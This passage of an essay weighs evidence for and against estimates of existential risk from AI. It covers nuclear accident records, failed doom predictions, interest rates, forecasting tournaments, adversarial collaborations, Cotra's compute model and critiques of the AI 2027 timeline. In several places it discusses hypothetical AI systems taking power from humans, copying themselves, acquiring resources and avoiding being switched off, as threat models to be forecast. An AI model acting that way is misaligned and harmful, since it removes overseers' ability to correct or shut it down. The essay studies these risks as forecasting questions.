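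This comparison is a little unfair to the 1975 team, who covered only American water-cooled reactors. Those have run for about 5,000 reactor-years and have had one meltdown. The team's estimate implies a 22% chance of at least one meltdown in that time, so one is not very surprising. If the true risk was 12 times smaller, as the industry's side thought likely, the chance was only 2%.

Sornette and colleagues warn that nobody can draw broad conclusions from so few accidents. They therefore turned to a larger record of 99 major and minor accidents from 1952 to 2009, each of which killed someone or caused more than $50,000 of damage. In that record, an accident ten times as expensive was only about five times as rare. The industry's models greatly underestimated how often very expensive accidents happen, by a factor of about 100 for billion-dollar accidents. Sornette and colleagues suspect that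 the models don't properly account for cascades, in which one failure sets off others.

Raju (2016), in *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents*, reaches the firmer conclusion that the accident record rules out the industry's analyses with very high confidence, even if safety standards varied over time and between regions. But reactors have changed. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), which covers 174 accidents, reports that they became much less frequent after Chernobyl, so averaging over the whole period would overstate the current rate.

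Critics could check the shuttle and reactor estimates against hundreds or thousands of trials of something similar, and those estimates were so small that a few accidents could discredit them. Carlsmith's 5% is much larger and concerns something that can happen only once, so people who want to check it from outside the model have to use other evidence.

### Failed predictions of doom

People have often predicted the end of the world. The followers of William Miller, an American preacher, expected it in October 1844. Every prediction of human extinction whose date has passed was wrong, and someone who knows nothing about AI can treat this as a reason to doubt the latest prediction.

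However, the record of failed predictions can't justify a very low probability. Suppose there have been 100 such predictions and all failed. The small-sample formula that gave Trump 10% to 12% then gives the next prediction a 1/102 chance of coming true, or about 1%. That is lower than Carlsmith's figure but well above zero. The result also depends on which predictions belong on the list, which is the reference-class problem again. Miller got his date from the Bible, and it isn't obvious that his mistake is much evidence about whether engineers are wrong to worry about their own products.

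A more basic objection is that nobody would survive to record a correct prediction of extinction. Anyone looking back will therefore find that every such prediction failed, whether the right probability was 1% or 50%. Tegmark and Bostrom raised the same problem about the safety case for colliders.

The objection weakens the record but doesn't make it worthless, because it applies only to disasters that leave no witnesses. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Billions of people would have survived to confirm this, but it didn't happen. If people who predict enormous disasters were usually right, there should be many correct predictions of famines, wars and collapses that killed a large part of humanity. Some warnings have been correct, such as those made before 2020 about a pandemic, but disasters on that scale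 have been very rare.

Survival itself may also be evidence that the risk is low. Someone who has pulled the trigger of a revolver a hundred times and is still alive should suspect that it isn't loaded, even though they couldn't have observed their own death. Whether humanity can reason this way about itself is disputed, for much the same reasons as the doomsday argument.

The record mainly shows that people are easily convinced that the end is near, so it counts most against anyone who worries because many other people do. Carlsmith already tried to allow for this in his inputs, so a critic who lowers his 5% estimate for the same reason may be counting the point twice.

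### Interest rates and growth forecasts

In 2023 Carlsmith wrote that he had become somewhat more sceptical of his own view because superforecasters gave lower estimates than he did, and because markets and academic economists seemed to think explosive growth from advanced AI less likely than he did. He reasoned that if higher estimates from the superforecasters would have made him more confident, lower ones had to make him less so.

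Market prices are attractive evidence because investors lose money when they are wrong. The most relevant price is probably the long-term interest rate. People who expect to be far richer in 20 years have little reason to save, and people who expect to be dead have none. If either belief were common, borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract savings. In a simple version of the standard theory,

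*r* = *δ* + *γg* + *h*.

Here *r* is the interest rate after inflation, *δ* is people's impatience, *g* is the yearly growth in what they consume, and *h* is the yearly chance that everyone dies. The term *γ* measures how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer.

If *γ* is 1 and people start to expect growth of 20% a year instead of 2%, the interest rate rises by 18 percentage points, which would be easy to see. The risk of extinction has a much smaller effect. A 5% risk spread evenly from 2023 to 2070 is about 0.11% a year, so it adds about a tenth of a percentage point to the interest rate. A 1% risk adds about 0.02 points. Even if investors were certain that one of these figures was right, nobody could tell from bond prices which one. A 50% risk would add about 1.5 points, which might be visible, so interest rates could be evidence against extreme pessimism.

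Investors who expect a catastrophe can't collect any winnings after it happens. They can profit only by borrowing money and spending it beforehand, which a pension fund can't do for its members.

Evidence about growth is also limited because it mostly bears on one of Carlsmith's inputs. If investors don't expect AI to transform the economy, that is a reason to lower the probability of premise 1, that people will be able to build APS systems. Lowering it from 65% to 40% reduces the overall estimate to 3.2%. Economists' forecasts also bear mainly on this premise, since economists know a lot about growth but have no special knowledge of whether AI systems will seek power. Carlsmith was describing the expectations of 2023, so anyone who repeats his argument would need to check what investors and economists expect now.

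### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A more direct check is to ask good forecasters for the total without giving them Carlsmith's premises. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the source of the two medians that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages, with rewards both for accurate forecasts and for arguments that improved other people's accuracy.

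Nobody can pay a prize for correctly predicting extinction, so, as Scott Alexander explains on Astral Codex Ten, the organisers mostly gave prizes for other things, including persuasive arguments, forecasts of smaller disasters and correct guesses about what other participants would say.

The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, and the experts' was 3%. For extinction from any cause, the medians were about 1% and 6%. After months of discussion, neither group had persuaded the other. The two groups gave similar answers on risks with plenty of past data, such as climate change, and differed most about events that have never happened.

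The tournament's forecasts are not directly comparable with Carlsmith's 5%. The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left. In Carlsmith's scenario, AI systems could take all power from humans and leave billions of people alive. This difference would lead someone who shared all his beliefs to give a lower figure in the tournament, although its later deadline of 2100 would raise the figure somewhat.

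It is also unclear how carefully the participants considered AI. Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters most worried about it, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He thought the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions, and he wanted to concentrate on a few central disagreements. Another participant recalled hardly any debate in their group. The low median therefore may not mean that skilled forecasters studied the case for AI risk and rejected it.

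A follow-up survey suggests that the superforecasters' low figure did not come only from doubt that human-level AI would arrive, so their forecast is not just another opinion about premise 1. When the institute asked them to assume that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070, their median rose only from 0.38% to 1%. They mostly disagreed with the pessimists about what would happen after it arrived.

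### How accurate the forecasters were

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and the institute's paper *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the forecasts on those questions. Four of the answers came from tests of AI. Three of the tests were benchmarks for mathematics problems (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and long-text comprehension (QuALITY), and the fourth was the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems achieved a gold-medal performance in July 2025. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

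| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. Each of the four results favours the experts by between 2 and 4 to 1. Together they favour the experts by much less than the about 65 to 1 that independent results would give, because all four depended on how fast the same kind of AI system improved.

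McCluskey suggested in 2023 that many superforecasters mistook recent AI progress for more of the same because anyone who followed AI through the headlines would have seen 75 years of exaggerated promises. This record of failed predictions misled them even though it was real and had no survivorship bias.

In 2026, the institute reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

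Over all 38 questions, however, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, and the experts were further off on the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat a rule that assumed nothing would change. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, this was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly.

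The institute then checked whether the more accurate participants had different views on extinction. The correlations were close to zero for every long-term risk it examined, and none was statistically significant. Accuracy on short-range questions is therefore no reason to prefer either 0.38% or 3%. But this isn't strong evidence that skill makes no difference, because many of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI and all of them covered at most three years. The next set of questions resolves in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

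The superforecasters' error about AI progress weakens their extinction forecast less than one might expect. Even if general AI were certain to arrive by 2070, their own answers would raise the risk of extinction only to about 1%. A figure like 5% is justified only if they were also wrong about how dangerous such systems are, which the 38 questions didn't test. Anyone who infers the second error from the first has to argue that the two are connected. They could be, since faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe, and people who underestimate what AI can do may also underestimate the harm it can do.

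Alexander found the tournament hard to dismiss because it combined subject experts with people who had proved their skill at forecasting. He lowered his own estimate of the risk from 33% to between 20% and 25%. He didn't lower it further because the arguments McCluskey reported from other participants seemed weak to him. His new estimate is roughly what he would get by giving the superforecasters' median a third of the weight and his original estimate two-thirds. If Carlsmith used the median in the same way, as the fallback figure in Ord and colleagues' formula, his 5% would fall to about 3.5%. Alexander's estimate would still be about six times Carlsmith's.

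## What happened when people argued over assumptions and over conclusions

Superforecasters and AI experts disagreed about as much after the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament as they had before it. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again, with fewer people, more time and one central question. The organisers roughly followed the assumptions-only view by asking people who disagreed about an overall estimate to find out why.

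### Eight weeks of looking for cruxes

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited eleven sceptics and eleven people concerned about AI. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts, all of whom had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%.

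Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read a series of essays on why AI might be dangerous and questioned specialists, including some from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two had to summarise each other's views.

They were forecasting whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The project defined this as extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. This definition, like the tournament's definition of extinction, is narrower than what Carlsmith counts as an existential catastrophe.

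| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Nearly all of the change in forecasts came from the concerned group, where six people lowered theirs and nobody raised one. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4, which they could have learned without talking to the other group. One had reconsidered how often other species died out after humans appeared, one had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that falls short of catastrophe, and one gave no reason. The arguments between the groups therefore explain little of the fall from 25% to 20%.

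The organisers checked whether the two groups had misunderstood each other by asking everyone at the end for the best three arguments on each side. For the sceptical side, both groups wrote that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical. The sceptics also correctly listed the difficulty of alignment and the pressure on companies to be careless as arguments for concern.

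A reader of Rosenberg and colleagues' forum summary noticed that the sceptics had missed one argument. It came first on the concerned group's list, and it claims that *survival* requires many things to go right. Soares made the same complaint about Carlsmith's model, and it concerns the structure of the estimate rather than any of its inputs. I wouldn't make too much of the omission, because the report supports this item only by quoting one participant's remark that "non-extinction looks conjunctive". But if the sceptics did overlook it, they worked for 80 hours without learning one of the main reasons their opponents' totals were so high.

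### What the best crux could do

The participants looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds about the risk, and which would usually be settled by 2030. They and the organisers produced about 250 ideas, and everyone made quick forecasts on the 33 most promising. For each, they estimated how likely the event was and how high they would consider the risk to be if the event happened.

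The best crux for bringing the groups together was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves without help, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Rosenberg and colleagues work through the answers of a typical pair, whom they call Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
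| Probability that METR finds these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if METR finds them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

If METR found these abilities, Blake and Yael would disagree *more*, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake would hardly react. They would get closer only if METR found nothing. Weighing the two outcomes, Rosenberg and colleagues expect the gap to shrink from 22.7 points to 21.5, or by about 5%. (The figures in the table give 21.7, which is slightly less progress still.)

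Even this small reduction depends on whose probabilities one uses. The calculation gives METR's finding a 22% chance, a compromise between Blake's answer and Yael's. With Yael's own 31.5%, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because she can't coherently expect new evidence to lower her estimate on average. With Blake's 15%, the expected gap falls to about 20.9 points, so Blake expects Yael to lower her estimate somewhat.

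A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% also can't coherently think there is more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%. The median sceptic would have gone from about 0.1% to 1% if METR found the abilities, but thought there was only a 1% chance that it would. Rosenberg and colleagues also point out that if one question could settle most of a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already. A result of 5% is therefore less damning than it sounds, although the authors had hoped for more.

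Another question would probably push people further apart. The question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk by 2030. Riley, a concerned participant who started at 30%, would drop to 15% if they did and rise to about 34% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic whose estimate was one in a billion, wouldn't move either way. She also thought the researchers were very unlikely to change their minds, so by her forecast the gap between her and Riley would grow by about a tenth.

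In both groups, people expected to learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. They may defer to their peers, or they may assume that people they trust would change their minds only because of important new evidence. In either case, their overall estimates depend partly on other people's overall estimates. Carlsmith's question about which premise to change would not reveal this.

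### Where the two groups still differed

Some supposed disagreements turned out to be small. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90% that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, and the concerned group gave 88%. The groups were also fairly close on whether AI would do severe harm within the next thousand years, by causing extinction, halving the population or making people's lives very bad. The sceptics put the probability of this at 30% and the concerned group put it at 40%.

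But the groups expected very different timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be for such a system to kill everyone, and how well society would respond to the danger. These questions overlap with Carlsmith's premises 3 to 5. Working on the assumptions showed the participants where they disagreed, but it didn't make their overall risk estimates converge.

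Rosenberg and colleagues think that some of the remaining disagreement comes from general views about the world. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. They also trusted multi-step theoretical arguments more than the sceptics did.

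Readers of the forum summary disagreed about this last difference. One suggested that it was a side effect of the positions people were defending, because a sceptic can say that nothing like this has ever happened, while a person who expects a break with the past has to explain in several steps how it would come about. Another reader accepted the explanation but thought it didn't help the concerned group, since long arguments about the future are usually wrong even when there is a good reason for making them.

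I think the second reader is right that the explanation doesn't make long arguments more reliable. Their unreliability is a reason to trust Carlsmith's whole argument less, as *Probing the Improbable* recommends, but it isn't one of his premises. A sceptic who doubts the argument for this reason could therefore truthfully say that no single premise looks wrong.

The difference between the totals may also matter less in practice than it seems. Several sceptics thought their own estimates were worryingly high. One said that governments should respond to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying in the same way as they would to a 25% chance.

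Small changes of mind are common in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked researchers who had worked with their opponents on various subjects whether anyone had shifted their beliefs. About 34% reported a shift, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group had learned when each side's theory held, which is useful even if nobody gives up a theory.

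### Whether sceptics just don't know the arguments

A simpler explanation for why experts disagree is that many of them have never studied the case for AI risk. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with professional or graduate-level experience of machine learning. Their answers fell roughly into two camps. Some regarded AI as a tool that people can control, and others expected it to become an agent that people can't control.

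Many respondents knew little about the relevant ideas. 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, or had only heard of it. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well. (The survey's abstract says that only 21% had *heard* of it, which its own figures contradict.) Of the people who knew about scalable oversight, methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest.

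Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from rejecting its premises. If so, a critic who finds the estimate absurd should read the argument. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking catastrophic risks overstated was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. The correlation also doesn't show that learning the ideas makes people worry, since people who already worry have more reason to learn them. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship on AI safety, so they were bound to be familiar with the ideas and concerned about the risks. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed replied.

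Field also tried to change people's minds. Each participant read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about advanced technology and the fourth an ordinary news story about AI. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the shift could have been due to chance. This was a weak test, since each text took less than five minutes to read. The sceptics who spent eight weeks looking for cruxes had a far stronger test, and their median hardly moved. Ignorance may explain why some machine-learning researchers dismiss the risk, but it doesn't explain those sceptics' views.

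### A forecast from the computing power of brains

Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet. People have also argued about when powerful AI will arrive, and some of those forecasts can be checked much sooner. Timing affects risk estimates, in Carlsmith's model mainly through premise 1, that people will be able to build APS systems by 2070.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, circulated a model of when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She used biology to estimate how much computation the training would take with 2020 methods. One estimate, roughly 10²⁴ operations, came from the computation a human brain performs while growing up. The highest, roughly 10⁴¹, came from the computation performed by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history. She gave most weight to figures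 in between, then allowed for cheaper chips, larger budgets and better algorithms. Her median date was about 2050.

Yudkowsky attacked this whole type of estimate in December 2021. He pointed out that the roboticist Hans Moravec had compared computers with brains in 1988 and predicted that machines would match people by about 2010. He argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that knowing how much one needs is almost no help in estimating how much the other needs. He compared the method to predicting AI from the fact that a brain runs on about 20 watts. He also expected powerful AI to come from methods that nobody had yet invented, which would make the cost of building it with 2020's methods irrelevant.

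Yudkowsky was objecting to the structure of Cotra's model, not asking her to change the value of an input. He declined to publish a forecast of his own, though he admitted that he behaved like someone whose median was well before 2050. He did give reasons that other people could examine, which Bensinger had not done when arguing against Carlsmith.

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, replied that the model was still useful as a rough upper limit on how long powerful AI would take, because if someone invents a better method, AI should arrive sooner than the calculation suggests. This defence is fair, but it concedes a lot, since someone who treats 2050 as a late limit can't also treat it as the best guess.

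In August 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040 because she had revised particular parts of her model. For example, she had come to think that AI could be transformative once it was good enough to speed up AI research, and that companies might be able to train such systems more cheaply than she had assumed. She moved in Yudkowsky's direction without accepting that the method was worthless.

Later evidence suggested that one of the inputs was wrong. Cotra had assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that for language models it had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, the computation needed falls to less than a hundredth in five years, compared with a quarter if it halves every two and a half years. Yudkowsky had been right to expect new methods to matter more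 than the model assumed. But a critic could have made a large part of that point by changing one number, and Cotra could then have calculated the effect on the forecast date.

Both of her medians are still well in the future in 2026, so neither has failed. But people can already check some of the inputs and revise the date without waiting until 2040.

### The growth curve behind "AI 2027"

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. None of its authors had 2027 as their median estimate, but they considered it plausible and published a computer simulation to support it. The simulation estimated when companies would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times faster and 30 times more cheaply than a human.

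In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the computational physicist titotal (2025) writes that he was at first happy to dismiss the forecast and wait for it to fail. He read the code only when the forecast kept spreading, so he had objected to its conclusion before he examined the model behind it.

Part of the simulation used METR's 80% "time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI system completes four times out of five. The simulation started with a horizon of 15 minutes in 2025 and calculated when it would be long enough for a superhuman coder. Of the two forecasters, Nikola Jurkovic put that threshold at about a month and a half of work and Eli Lifland put it at ten years.

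Each gave about a 40% probability to a "superexponential" curve, meaning one that grows faster than an exponential. On this curve, the first doubling of the horizon takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time taken by *all* the doublings, however many there are, is then

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months.

The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months. If *H*₀ is the starting horizon, *T*₀ the first doubling time and *α* the 10% reduction, the horizon at time *t* is

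*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ × (1 − *αt*/*T*₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − *α*)).

The exponent is negative, about −6.6, so the horizon goes to infinity as the bracket approaches zero. The bracket reaches zero when *t* equals *T*₀/*α*, regardless of *H*₀. When titotal put 2030 into the equation, he got a complex number, because 2030 is after the date when the curve reaches infinity.

A Reddit user had found a symptom of this by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The effect of such a change on the time needed to reach Jurkovic's threshold is easy to calculate if we take the threshold as 250 hours of work and leave out the simulation's other adjustments.

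| Starting horizon | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 206 months | 45 months |

Making the first AI system 60 billion times worse adds more than 13 years on an ordinary exponential curve, but only 15 months on the superexponential one.

In the full simulation, the most common arrival date with a start of 15 nanoseconds was still the middle of 2026, but the median was 2035. The starting point did affect the forecast as a whole, since many of the runs that didn't use the superexponential curve must have given dates years later. But anyone who looked only at the peak of the graph would have seen a confident forecast that systems able to do practically nothing would reach superhuman coding within about a year.

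The Reddit user's test was a refutation by parallel case, like Grace's comparison of AI with corporations. In this case, though, the code was public and only about 300 lines long, so titotal could go on to find the exact step that produced the result. *The practical value of flawed models* describes how its author, while trying out the simulation, had set the probability of superexponential growth to about zero because it looked suspicious, but had not investigated further. The change to that input was reasonable, but the author hadn't seen how strange the curve was.

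titotal found other faults too.

- The simulation treated the 10% reduction as certain, although it was one of the most influential numbers in the model.
- Even the "exponential" runs grew faster than exponentially, because a separate part of the code assumed that AI would speed up AI research. Run backwards, that part implied that progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of the help researchers had been getting from AI was 3% to 30%.
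- In the forecasters' preferred version, they had fitted a curve to scores on a test of AI research skills, but the simulation used dates that they had chosen themselves. titotal first called the write-up false on this point, then withdrew the charge when he found the dates in a table, though he still thought it misleading.

Finding a fault in the curve didn't show that the date was wrong. titotal fitted two curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers, and both matched the past about equally well. By 2030, one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a few months. He then drew six curves, each defensible depending on which data someone trusted, and their predictions for when the superhuman coder would arrive ranged from within a year to never. He refused to offer his own forecast because he thought it would only encourage overconfidence.

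Lifland had checked the critique for errors before it came out. He replied for himself and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster who had reviewed Carlsmith's report. They thanked titotal, paid him $500 for the mistakes he had found, and promised to fix most of them. They still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and they challenged critics to build a better model. They first wrote that the critique wouldn't move their median significantly, but Lifland later added that it plausibly would.

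The challenge to do better is weaker than it sounds. A critic who shows that a curve reaches infinity on a fixed date has found a real fault, even if he has no other curve to offer. But people who have to make plans still need some date, and they won't always be able to follow titotal's advice to choose plans that work under extreme uncertainty. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomed his criticisms but argued that in several places he demanded too close a match with past data.

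Shortly before the critique appeared, Lifland had released an updated model with a median of 2030 in his preferred version, about two years later than before. It treated the 10% as uncertain, though it also gave about a 90% chance that growth would become superexponential at some point. At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project released a new model that put the full automation of coding a few years later than the original had, mainly because the project now expected AI to speed up research less in the meantime. titotal had criticised how the original model handled this speedup, but it isn't clear how much of the change was due to him.

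In early 2026 the authors graded their scenario, AI 2027, against what had happened in 2025. Progress on the things they could measure had gone at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of their other predictions for the year were about on schedule. In the scenario, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of that pace it would take about 35 months and arrive in early 2028. This gives some support to people who found 2027 absurdly early, but a delay of a year is much smaller than most of them probably had in mind.
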